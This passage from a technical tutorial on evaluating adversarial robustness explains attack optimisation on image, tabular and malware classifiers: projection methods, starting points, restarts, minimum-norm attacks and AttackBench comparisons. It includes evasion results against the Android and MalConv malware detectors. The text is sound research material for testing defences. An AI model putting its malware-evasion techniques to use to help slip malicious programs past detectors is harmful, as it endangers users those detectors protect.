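where wⱼ is the auxiliary variable that the attack optimises. The drawback is that the derivative of xⱼ with respect to wⱼ shrinks near both ends of the range. It is 0.5 for a medium value of 0.5 and only about 0.02 for a bright value of 0.99, so a gradient step changes bright and dark values much less than medium ones. Values of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite wⱼ. The attacker could map wⱼ to the range that an ℓ∞ budget permits in the same way, but the best ℓ∞ perturbations tend to lie at the ends of that range, where the derivative vanishes.

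The Frank–Wolfe method, an older algorithm for constrained optimisation, avoids projection by never stepping outside a convex feasible set. At each step, the attacker finds the feasible point s that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1

The new point lies on the line between two feasible points, so it is feasible too. In the untargeted three-class example, s is the corner (0.40, 1.00), and a step with γ = 0.5 goes from (0.50, 0.95) to (0.45, 0.975). For an ℓ₁ budget with a box, the attacker finds s by changing the values with the largest derivatives, each as far as the box allows, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein derive the same rule for the steepest ℓ₁ step and calculate that it changes about 25 values on average at a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10.

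Unless γ = 1, each Frank–Wolfe step covers only part of the distance to s, so the attack approaches a corner without reaching it. A projected sign step reaches a corner easily, which is an advantage for ℓ∞ attacks on nearly linear models.

### A shared budget with local caps

The preprint *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) combines a shared ℓ₁ budget with limits on how much individual values can change. The average change per colour value may not exceed 4/255, and each location in the image has its own cap, typically around 12/255. If every cap were 12/255, the attacker could use the whole budget by changing a third of the values by that amount.

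A cap only reduces the room γᵢ in the exact formula for ℓ₁ with a box, so that formula still applies. Shirian and Vadaei use a simpler method, clipping to the caps, then to the box, and applying soft-thresholding last. Soft-thresholding only shrinks the perturbation, so it can't violate the caps or the box. If the clipped perturbation is over budget, soft-thresholding reduces it to exactly the budget, so this order doesn't leave budget unused as the reverse order does. It may still distribute the budget differently from the exact projection, but the effect on attack success was negligible. Switching to the exact projection changed the success rate from 19.6% to 19.4% on CIFAR-10, from 37.9% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet, a net difference of two images in each test.

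How the attack distributed its changes mattered much more. Shirian and Vadaei adapted Auto-PGD and a related attack to the joint limits and found that both spread their changes almost evenly, with the most sensitive 10% of locations receiving only about 11% of the total change. They then added a term to the loss that rewards changes where the gradient at the original image is large and penalises them elsewhere. This raised that share to 19–30%, and attack success rose by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best adapted attack on each of ten models. But they acknowledge that a version of Croce and Hein's specialised ℓ₁ attack is still stronger, so the new term may mostly compensate for attacks that were badly suited to a shared budget.

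One of their control experiments also shows that such attacks fall short of a perfect search. Removing the local caps only adds perturbations to the feasible set, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without them. Yet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, attack success fell from 19.6% to 18.3% when the caps were removed. The attack without caps therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13 images on which the attack with caps had succeeded.

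### Tables with linked columns

In data such as loan applications or network traffic, even a small change can produce an impossible input. If a table lists a monthly payment, the number of months and the total repayment, an attacker can't change one of them alone. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of constraint: features that the attacker can't change, upper and lower bounds, types (such as whole numbers or categories), and relationships between features.

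Bounds and unchangeable features are easy to handle. Bounds only require clipping, and *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, keeps unchangeable features fixed by setting their gradient entries to 0. Relationships between features are harder because the set of valid inputs may be non-convex, and the attacker may have no practical way to find the nearest valid point.

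Simonetto and colleagues' attack, CAPGD, adapts Auto-PGD to tabular data and handles relationships between features in two ways. It adds a penalty to the loss for each violated rule. For a rule such as a ≤ b, the penalty could be max(0, a − b), which is zero when the input obeys the rule and grows with the violation. After the projection, a repair step also recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others.

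Repairing a perturbation can give a different result from projecting it. Suppose the third of three features must equal the sum of the other two, and the tentative perturbation is (0.3, 0.3, 0). The repair changes it to (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), which preserves the changes to the first two features. However, the repaired perturbation has an ℓ₂ norm of 0.73, which exceeds the budget of 0.5 that Simonetto and colleagues use, so the attacker has to check the budget again after a repair. Projection gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.2), the nearest perturbation that satisfies the constraint. This is well within the budget but reduces the changes to the first two features by two thirds.

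Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with its predecessor, CPGD, on five neural networks per dataset. They attacked only inputs from the class that matters most, such as phishing links or rejected loans. If an attack returned an invalid input, they counted the model as correct. The table shows the range of accuracies over the five networks.

| Dataset | Relationships between features | Before the attack | Under CPGD | Under CAPGD |
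|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing links) | 14 linear | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
| LCLD (loans) | non-linear | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| CTU (network traffic) | 360 linear | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |

Most of the networks that looked robust under CPGD were not. CPGD's step size started at ε/10 and was divided by ten after each seventh of the run, so the point hardly moved most of the time. CAPGD adapts its step size, adds momentum and tries a random starting point, so the repair step can't account for all of the improvement over CPGD.

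CAPGD had no effect on any CTU network, but this is not good evidence of robustness either. Simonetto and colleagues also combined CAPGD with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that uses the model's output probabilities and no gradients. In one case, the combination lowered accuracy by 96.1 points more than CAPGD alone. A gap that large is possible only if CAPGD left nearly all the inputs correctly classified, as it did on CTU. The 360 rules probably kept the gradient search from finding adversarial examples that still existed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since used CAPGD and the combined attack to test large pre-trained models for tables.

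### When no real input matches the solution

Many models take as input a list of features, x = φ(z), that a program computes from an original object z, such as a file, a transaction or a recording. An attack on x therefore produces only a feature list x*. It is a real threat only if the attacker can also produce an object z* whose features φ(z*) equal x*, or are close enough to x* to fool the model, and if z* still does what the attacker needs.

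This can fail in several ways. The features may contradict each other, as in a table with a wrong total. They may include a fractional count if the attack treated counts as continuous. An object with these features may exist in principle, but the attacker may have no way to construct it. A program can also have exactly the desired features but no longer run, or no longer do what it did before.

An attacker can test a solution by constructing the object it describes, recomputing its features and giving them to the model. Pintor and colleagues did this for a network that recognises four spoken keywords with 99% accuracy. The network's input is a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. A changed spectrogram may not match any sound exactly, because neighbouring columns describe overlapping stretches of the recording. Pintor and colleagues therefore used an approximate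 method to convert each changed spectrogram into a sound, then computed that sound's spectrogram and tested it on the network. The attack still worked after this conversion, with a robust accuracy of 0%.

For malware detectors, researchers usually restrict the attack to changes that should leave the program working. Robust accuracy is then the share of malicious programs that the detector still recognises. Pintor and colleagues tested an Android detector that uses a linear support vector machine. The attack could only add objects to an app, which ensured that the altered features matched an app that someone could build. Robust accuracy was 0.58 with up to 5 added objects and 0.00 with up to 25.

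These figures are more reliable than most because the detector is linear. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack can't run into misleading local minima. Pintor and colleagues' six checks for failed attacks also found no problem. But the figures apply only to this set of changes. An attacker who could also remove or rewrite parts of an app would have a larger feasible set, and the detector's worst-case accuracy at 5 changes could be even lower.

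The Windows detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's bytes. Byte values are labels with no meaningful distance between them, so byte 65 is not necessarily more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200. MalConv converts each byte into a vector, and a gradient step on these vectors usually ends at a point that matches no byte. The attacker has to convert that point back to an actual byte value, which can undo some of the progress made by the step.

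Pintor and colleagues repeated an existing evaluation of MalConv on 100 malicious programs, all of which the model had recognised before the attack. The attack changed each program's structure in a way designed to preserve its function, and robust accuracy fell to 0.26. The checks found that the model's final layer interfered with the gradients, and that the attack failed on 3 of 10 programs even without a limit on the perturbation. On 12% of the programs, the attack found a successful version but returned a later, unsuccessful one. Counting these as successes would by itself lower the robust accuracy to about 0.14.

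## Where the attack starts and which point it returns

The step and the projection determine how an attack moves from one point to the next. The attacker must also choose where to start and which point on the path to return, and a poor choice of either can make a weak model look robust.

### The original input

The simplest starting point is x itself. It involves no randomness, so anyone can repeat the run exactly, and no input value has to move further than ε to reach the edge of the budget. It is usually good enough against a model without defences.

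With some defended models, such as distilled networks, the gradient at the original input x can be zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. A non-zero gradient can lead the attack the wrong way. Suppose the attacker can change a single value by up to 0.10 in either direction, and the margin loss at x is 0.20. Increasing the value lowers the loss to 0.15 at +0.03, after which the loss climbs again. Decreasing the value first raises the loss to 0.22 at −0.02, then lowers it steadily to −0.05 at −0.10, where the model makes an error. An attack that starts at x and takes small steps follows the gradient to +0.03 and gets stuck there.

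### A random point within the budget

PGD with an ℓ∞ budget usually draws each entry of the first perturbation at random between −ε and ε. In the example, every start below −0.02 leads to the error. These starts cover a width of 0.08 in a range 0.20 wide, so a random start succeeds 40% of the time.

When the input has thousands of values, random starts are much more alike in their effect on the model. If the loss is linear in the d input values and its derivatives all have the same magnitude, a random start typically changes the loss by 1/√(3d) of what the best perturbation could achieve. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, that is about 1%. A random start can move an attack off an isolated flat spot, but it barely changes the logits, so it is unlikely to help against a distilled network, where the softmax should stay saturated at almost every random point.

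Libraries differ in where the attack they call PGD starts. In version 2.3.0 of Foolbox, according to the library's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation, the standard PGD attack starts at the original input, and a separate attack adds the random start. In the Torchattacks library, PGD starts at a random point by default.

### A start that spreads out the model's outputs

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starting points by their effect on the logits. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, which gives a vector w. They then take a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

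xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + η · sign(∇ₓ Σₖ wₖfₖ(xᵢ)))

Here η is the step size. Two such steps are enough, and the ordinary attack begins where they end. Each restart uses new weights.

In the three-class example, the weights (−0.5, 0.2, 0.8) for A, B and C give the gradient (−1.5, 2.6). With a step of 0.10, the start moves to the corner (0.40, 1.00), where the model already outputs B. The weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) give the gradient (1.5, 0.6) and move the start to (0.60, 1.00), where the margin loss is 0.50, higher than at the original input. This is acceptable because these steps are meant to vary the starting point, and the attack lowers the loss afterwards.

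On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with random starts. Two ordinary PGD steps gave 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights, not the extra steps.

Tashiro and colleagues also compared the two kinds of start using the same amount of computation. Each attack had 20 restarts, and the diversified version used two of its steps to find the start. The table shows the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained models.

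| Dataset | Random starts | Diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-10 gain is small in absolute terms, but matching it with other attacks would have taken far more computation. The diversified attack used 400 gradient computations per image, while Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD needed 180,000 to reach a similar robust accuracy of 44.51%. With 3,000 computations, the diversified attack lowered robust accuracy to 44.00%, about the same as MultiTargeted achieved with 60 times as many.

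Diversified starts made almost no difference on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that they help more when a model is less linear. But Gowal and colleagues found that the same kind of MNIST model is far from linear, so the reason for the small gain is unclear.

With ten restarts on ImageNet, the method also reduced the average ℓ₂ perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, from 1.58 with random starts to 1.32.

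### An image from another class

An attacker can also start from a real image that the model assigns to a wrong class and move back towards x. Pintor and colleagues credit this approach to Brendel and colleagues' *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). Starting there avoids the flat region around x, and a targeted attack can start inside the target class.

Such an image is nearly always outside the budget, and projecting it immediately removes most of its difference from x. If a pixel has a value of 0.20 in x and 0.70 in the other image, projection onto an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduces the 0.70 to about 0.23. Little more than the direction from x to the other image remains, and the model may well classify the result correctly again. This start is therefore most useful for attacks that stay outside the budget at first and shrink the perturbation gradually.

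### Starting without gradients

The start matters more to an attacker who sees only labels. They can choose a direction of +1s and −1s, one for each input value, and use binary search to find how far the image must move along it before the label changes. They then flip some of the signs and check whether the distance has shrunk. Since each query reveals only one label, correcting a poor initial direction takes many queries.

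Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, build the first direction from the image, without any queries. They split the image into small blocks, describe each block by its frequencies, as JPEG does, and measure how much each frequency varies between blocks. Then they draw noise that varies in the same way, convert it back into pixels and keep only the signs. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the label changed at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.362 for the direction towards an image from another class.

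With 500 queries per image, the full attack on a vision transformer succeeded on 85.5% of images from the new start and 70.5% from Gaussian noise. But its search step was designed to exploit the pattern in the new start. An older search method succeeded on 75.5% of images from the new start and 76.5% when it started from an image of another class. On an adversarially trained model, the older method did worse from the new start (28.5%) than from a direction that brightens every value (45.0%). A short distance to the boundary therefore does not by itself make a start good.

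### Restarts

An attacker who starts at random can run the attack several times and keep the best result. If one run succeeds on an input with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of r runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

In the one-value example, p is 0.4, so the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. If p is 0.01, the probability is only 63% with 100 runs, and it takes 299 runs to reach 95%.

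For a single input and freshly drawn starts, the runs are independent and the formula holds. It fails when applied to a whole test set, because p differs between inputs. Suppose p is 0.4 for half the images and 0 for the rest. One run then succeeds on 20% of images on average. With p = 0.2, the formula predicts 89% success after ten runs, but the true figure is just under 50%. Outcomes are correlated across the test set, so if the first run fails on an image, the second is more likely to fail on it too.

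Real attacks probably have this problem because the model's outputs at different random starts are so similar. Runs from these starts often reach the same region of the loss, so on a given image either most runs succeed or most fail. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 runs per image ended with very similar losses, which is consistent with this explanation. Diversified starts can help by raising p for some of the images on which most runs fail.

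Restarts add nothing if the runs are identical, as when a deterministic attack always starts at x. Runs can also be identical by accident. Auto-PGD in Torchattacks makes one run by default and uses a fixed seed of 0 for its random start, so calling it twice with the default settings should repeat the run.

### When to run longer instead

The same computation can pay for one long run or several short ones. To decide between them, the attacker can look at the cumulative minimum of the loss, the lowest value reached so far:

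L̂ᵢ = min(L(x₀), …, L(xᵢ))

Unlike the loss, this curve never rises, so a few bad steps don't obscure the overall trend. If it is still falling at the end, the run was probably too short. If it has been flat for a long time, restarting from a new point is usually better than continuing.

Pintor and colleagues turn this into a number, the share of the total improvement that came in the last k steps:

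D = (L̂ₙ₋ₖ − L̂ₙ) / (L̂₀ − L̂ₙ)

They use k = 10 and consider a run incomplete if D is at least 1%. This setting makes the check uninformative for a ten-step run, such as the original attack on the diverse ensemble of networks, because the last ten steps are the whole run and D equals 1 whenever the loss has fallen at all. The much stronger result with 100 steps is better evidence that the original attack was too short.

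Suppose an attacker can compute 1,000 gradients for an image. If a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability 0.89, so a single run of 1,000 steps is better only if its success probability is higher than that. But if reaching an adversarial example takes at least 150 steps, all ten short runs will fail.

Running an attack with fixed sign steps for longer is also useless once it enters one of the cycles that Doldo and colleagues detect, so the remaining computation is better used for new starts.

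### Choosing the best point

The selection line needs a precise rule for "best":

1. If any points on the path fool the attacked model, return the one with the lowest attack loss among them.
2. If none do, return the point with the lowest attack loss overall.

Cross-entropy can rank a point that doesn't fool the model above one that does, so the attack should check for success before comparing losses. With the logit margin, the check is unnecessary, because the point with the lowest loss fools the model if any point does.

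Consider an untargeted attack of four steps on the logit margin:

| Point | Margin loss | Fools the model | Cumulative minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.30 | no | 0.30 |
| x₁ | 0.08 | no | 0.08 |
| x₂ | −0.02 | yes | −0.02 |
| x₃ | 0.05 | no | −0.02 |
| x₄ | 0.01 | no | −0.02 |

The rule returns x₂, the third point. A program that returned the last point instead would give x₄ and report a failure, even though the attack had found an adversarial example two steps earlier.

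Keeping track of the best point takes almost no extra computation. The program already runs the model on each point to compute the gradient, and this gives the logits. Only the last point needs an extra forward pass, because the attack doesn't compute a gradient there. A program that skips this pass can miss a success in the final step.

An attack can also avoid losing a successful example by stopping as soon as it finds one, as Foolbox 2.3.0 did by default. This saves computation, but the example may have only just crossed the class boundary. If the loss in the table had continued to −0.30, an attack that stopped at x₂ would have missed an example that the model misclassified much more confidently. Stopping early doesn't change robust accuracy on the same model, but it can matter if the attacker wants to use the example on another model.

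### The last-point error in attack libraries

Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned the last point in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks:

| Library | Version with the error |
|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 1.11.0 |
| Foolbox | 3.3.3 |
| Torchattacks | 3.2.6 |

At the time, the four libraries together had about 12,000 stars on GitHub, which roughly indicates how many evaluations the error may have affected. Foolbox probably acquired the error after version 2.3.0, because that version stopped a run at its first success and so couldn't lose the adversarial example it had found.

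The habit was still common when Cinà and colleagues compared implementations in 2024, so a newer version of a library may not have fixed it. The documented PGD settings in Torchattacks cover the budget, step size, number of steps and random start, but not which point to return. SecML, which Pintor and colleagues used for their experiments, has a routine that searches for the best solution found so far. With other libraries, users can add the wrapper that Pintor and colleagues propose, which records the best point during the run and returns it at the end.

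Pintor and colleagues detect the error with a check they call silent success, which flags an input if the returned point does not fool the attacked model but another point on the path does. The check flagged nothing when they attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, where the loss fell smoothly. The error matters most when the loss changes erratically, because the attack can then easily leave a successful region.

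One such model is k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so nearby inputs can produce very different results. Its robust accuracy was 67% under the original attack, but the check found a silent success on 23% of the images. Returning the best point would by itself have lowered robust accuracy to 44%. Pintor and colleagues also averaged the gradient over many nearby points and took more steps, which lowered robust accuracy to 9%.

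The check flagged 33% of the images when applied to a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it. These can't all be missed successes, because the model's robust accuracy was only 32%. The randomness probably explains the mismatch, since the model may misclassify an image once and classify it correctly the next time. Against a randomised model, the attacker should test each candidate several times and prefer the one the model misclassifies most often.

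### Selecting a point with a surrogate

If the attack runs on a surrogate, the two models may disagree about which point is best. In this invented example, a negative margin again means an error:

| Point | Margin on the surrogate | Margin on the attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| x₁ | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| x₃ | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| x₄ | −0.25 | 0.02 |

An attacker who can query the attacked model should test each point on it and return the one that works best, which here is x₃. This takes one query per point, or five in this example. If the attacked model outputs only labels, the attacker can still see which points succeed and choose among those by the surrogate's loss.

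An attacker without queries can select a point using only the surrogate and would return x₄, which fails on the attacked model. Stopping at the surrogate's first error would return x₂, which also fails. An evaluation meant to represent this attacker must therefore select the point using only the surrogate too. If the evaluator tries every point on the attacked model and keeps the one that works, the result describes a stronger attacker who can query that model.

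AutoAttack causes a different problem because it returns the original input when it finds no adversarial example. This does not affect robust accuracy when the surrogate is also the attacked model, since that model classifies both the original and every failed attempt correctly.

In a transfer test, however, an attempt that fails on the surrogate might still fool the attacked model. Suppose both models classify 1,000 images correctly, and AutoAttack succeeds on 550 of them on the surrogate. If 330 of those also fool the attacked model, its measured robust accuracy is 67%. But AutoAttack returns the other 450 images unchanged, so the attacked model is bound to classify them correctly. If AutoAttack had instead returned its best failed attempt for each of these images, and 135 of those attempts had fooled the attacked model, the measured robust accuracy would have been 53.5%. A more robust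 surrogate leaves more images untested in this way, which makes the attacked model appear more robust.

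## Searching for the smallest perturbation, and how attacks compare

A fixed-budget attack tests a model at a single value of ε. If it succeeds, a much smaller perturbation might have worked too, and if it fails, a slightly larger one might have succeeded. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ₚ

subject to: the model misclassifies x + δ, and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

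A larger perturbation allows a lower loss, so attacks must trade one against the other. Fixed-budget attacks cap the size of the perturbation and minimise the loss, which tends to produce confident errors. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The resulting examples lie only just across the class boundary and often fail on other models.

In the untargeted three-class example, the fixed-budget attack used its full budget of 0.10 and ended at (0.40, 1.00). The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the class is about 0.067. Raising x₂ to its limit of 1 reduces the margin from 0.30 to 0.20, and lowering x₁ by 0.067 removes the remaining 0.20.

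A minimum-norm attack returns a distance d(x) for each input, which is 0 if the model is wrong from the start. These distances give the robust accuracy at every budget:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

The attack may miss a closer error, so d(x) is an upper bound on the true smallest distance. The curve therefore never falls below worst-case accuracy. The whole curve is useful because the ranking of models can depend on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by at least five places.

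Gradient descent can't enforce the misclassification constraint directly, because the predicted class has no useful derivative. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they get around this.

### Stepping to an estimated boundary

DeepFool treats the logits as linear near the current point and calculates the distance to each class boundary. The ℓ2 distance is the margin between the two logits divided by the length of the margin's gradient. In the three-class example, A's logit exceeds B's by 0.30 and the margin's gradient is (3, −2), so the boundary with B is 0.30/√13 ≈ 0.083 away. A's logit exceeds C's by 0.45 and the gradient is (3, −4), so the boundary with C is 0.45/5 = 0.090 away. The boundary with B is closer, so DeepFool moves the point towards it, by (−0.069, +0.046).

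The logits in the example are linear, so one step is enough. In a deep network the boundaries curve, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the class changes. It then stops, even if the point it has reached is much further from x than necessary.

FAB uses a similar linear estimate but continues after the first success. It moves part of the way back towards x, estimates the boundary again from there, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

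### A penalty instead of a budget

Carlini and Wagner's attack replaces the constraint with a penalty. In a simplified untargeted form that uses the logit margin, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, 0)

The result depends on the weight c. In the three-class example, c = 0.02 gives δ = (−0.03, +0.02), which leaves a margin of 0.17. Raising c to 0.04 gives δ = (−0.06, +0.04), which leaves a margin of 0.04. When c is about 0.046 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary with B, at the same point that DeepFool found.

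As in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the attacker has to search for a suitable c, which differs between inputs. Most implementations use 10,000 steps by default.

### A radius that shrinks and grows

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) and the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) keep the projection of the general algorithm but change the budget during the run. In its basic form, the rule is

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current point fools the model

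ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it does not

DDN is an ℓ2 attack that rescales δ to length exactly ε after each step. FMN works with all four norms and reduces γ during the run so that the radius settles.

The table shows the rule applied to the three-class example with an ℓ∞ radius, assuming each step is long enough to reach the best corner of the current feasible set. Once the radius exceeds 0.05, x₂ is at its limit and the margin at that corner is 0.20 − 3ε.

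| Radius ε | Margin | Fools the model | Change of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1000 | −0.100 | yes | −20% |
| 0.0800 | −0.040 | yes | −16% |
| 0.0672 | −0.002 | yes | −12% |
| 0.0591 | 0.023 | no | +8% |
| 0.0639 | 0.008 | no | +4% |
| 0.0664 | 0.001 | no | – |

The selection line now returns the successful point with the smallest perturbation, 0.0672, which is less than 1% above the true minimum of 0.0667. The attack needs no outer loop because it adjusts the trade-off as it runs.

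### A smooth version of the ℓ₀ count

The ℓ₀ norm is harder to minimise because it only counts changed values. Shrinking a change from 0.30 to 0.03 leaves the count the same, so the count has no slope for an attacker to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

| Size of one change | True count | Smooth count |
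|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.99 |

The attack minimises the smooth count divided by d, plus a loss that equals 1 plus the margin while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong. The smooth count divided by d is always below 1, so any successful perturbation has a lower total than any failed one, and the attack doesn't need to search for a weight like c. While the model is wrong, only the count has a gradient, so the attack shrinks the perturbation. If the model becomes right again, the gradient of the margin returns and pushes the perturbation back towards causing an error.

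Many tiny changes can add little to the smooth count, so after each step σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to exactly 0. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 times the step size after a success, and falls by the same amount after a failure. The step size starts at 1 and decays during the run.

Suppose δ is (0.50, 0.32, 0.05). The initial threshold removes the third change. If the other two still fool the model, three such successes early in the run raise the threshold past 0.32, which removes the second change too. If the model then classifies the input correctly, the threshold falls and smaller changes can return.

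In an experiment by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero changed every input value slightly when run without the threshold. With the threshold, it changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ₁ attacks, compared with 52 for FMN. On one defended ImageNet model, the medians were 23 for σ-zero and 58 for FMN. Brendel and colleagues' attack, started from an image of another class, had a median of 31 but took 178 seconds per image, compared with under 6 for σ-zero.

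### Searching over ε

An attacker can also turn any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it at different budgets. They double ε after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds. They then run a binary search between the two.

Suppose an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on an image whenever ε is at least 5.3/255. Starting from 1/255, the search fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. It then tests 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. After ten runs the attacker has an adversarial example with a perturbation of at most 5.3125/255.

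The method has two weaknesses. It divides the available gradient steps among the runs, so a total of 1,000 steps leaves only 100 for each of the ten runs. It also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε will succeed at every larger one. This would be true if the attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, because the larger feasible set contains the smaller one, but a real attack can take a different path at the larger ε and get stuck. A single failure of this kind can make the search settle on too large an ε.

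Converting in the other direction is simpler. To compare a minimum-norm attack with a fixed-budget one at a given ε, the evaluator counts the inputs with d(x) ≤ ε. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested both kinds on six undefended models, with an ℓ₁ budget of 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

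| Attacked model | Auto-PGD (fixed-budget) | FMN (minimum-norm) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 63.5 | 76.0 |

Neither kind of attack is best in every case. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Auto-PGD missed adversarial examples that existed. Its success rate rose to 67.3% when Shirian and colleagues limited the change in each value to 4/255, even though this limit only removed perturbations from the feasible set.

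### How AttackBench scores an attack

Papers that introduce attacks often compare them on different models, with different measures and different amounts of computation. AttackBench compares 102 implementations under the same conditions. Cinà and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model per dataset. They report 815 experiments, although the counts they list for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

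Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes, which allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one of each. Beyond the limit, the benchmark's software returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack cannot progress further. Fixed-budget attacks had to fit a ten-run search over ε into the same 2,000 passes.

The benchmark's optimality score compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε with a reference curve. The reference uses, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. If ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, ρ₀ the accuracy on unaltered images, and A the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀, then

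score = 100 · (ρ₀ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A_reference)

A score of 100 means the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image, and a score of 0 means it never succeeded within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack finds 1, 3, 3 and 4, so it misses the best known distance on the second image. Since ρ₀ is 1, each area is the average distance, which is 2.75 for the attack and 2.5 for the reference. With ε₀ = 4, the score is 100 × 1.25/1.5 ≈ 83.

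If the hardest image instead had a distance of 40 for both, the same miss would give a score of 99. A few very robust images can therefore push all the scores towards 100, so a gap of one or two points near the top may matter more than it looks. The reference is also only the best result from the attacks tested, so the true smallest perturbations may be smaller.

### The leading attacks

An attack's overall score on a dataset is its average score across the models for that dataset. The table shows the two highest overall scores on CIFAR-10 under each norm.

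| Norm | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 |
| ℓ₁ | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 |
| ℓ₂ | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 |

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty weight as it runs. Targeted Auto-PGD tries several target classes, but any misclassification counts as a success.

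Only σ-zero has a large lead, under ℓ₀. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, yet with a search over ε it matches or nearly matches the best minimum-norm attacks under the other norms. The search can be slow. Under ℓ₁ on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 98.0 to PDPGD's 97.3 but took about three times as long.

The averages obscure very poor results on individual models. Under ℓ∞, FAB from the AdvLib library scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the CIFAR-10 models, but only 0.6 on k-winners-take-all. It fooled that model on 99.9% of the images, but with perturbations much larger than necessary. FAB uses the gradient's length to estimate the distance to the boundary, and the model's erratic gradients probably made these estimates inaccurate. DeepFool, which relies on the same kind of estimate, scored 0.9 on this model, while AdvLib's Auto-PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient under ℓ∞, scored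 95.8. The single failure lowers FAB's average from about 98 to 78, so an evaluator who relies on the overall ranking could overlook an attack that works very well on most of the models.

Some of the benchmark's developers also helped design the winning attacks. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio co-developed σ-zero, and Rony co-developed DDN. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can check the ranking.

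### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Under ℓ₁ on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9, while the version in the ART library scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues trace the gap to the number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra runs use up passes at each ε, so the search ends before it reaches the smaller values. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, so ART's default could be an advantage in an evaluation at a single ε with no limit on passes.

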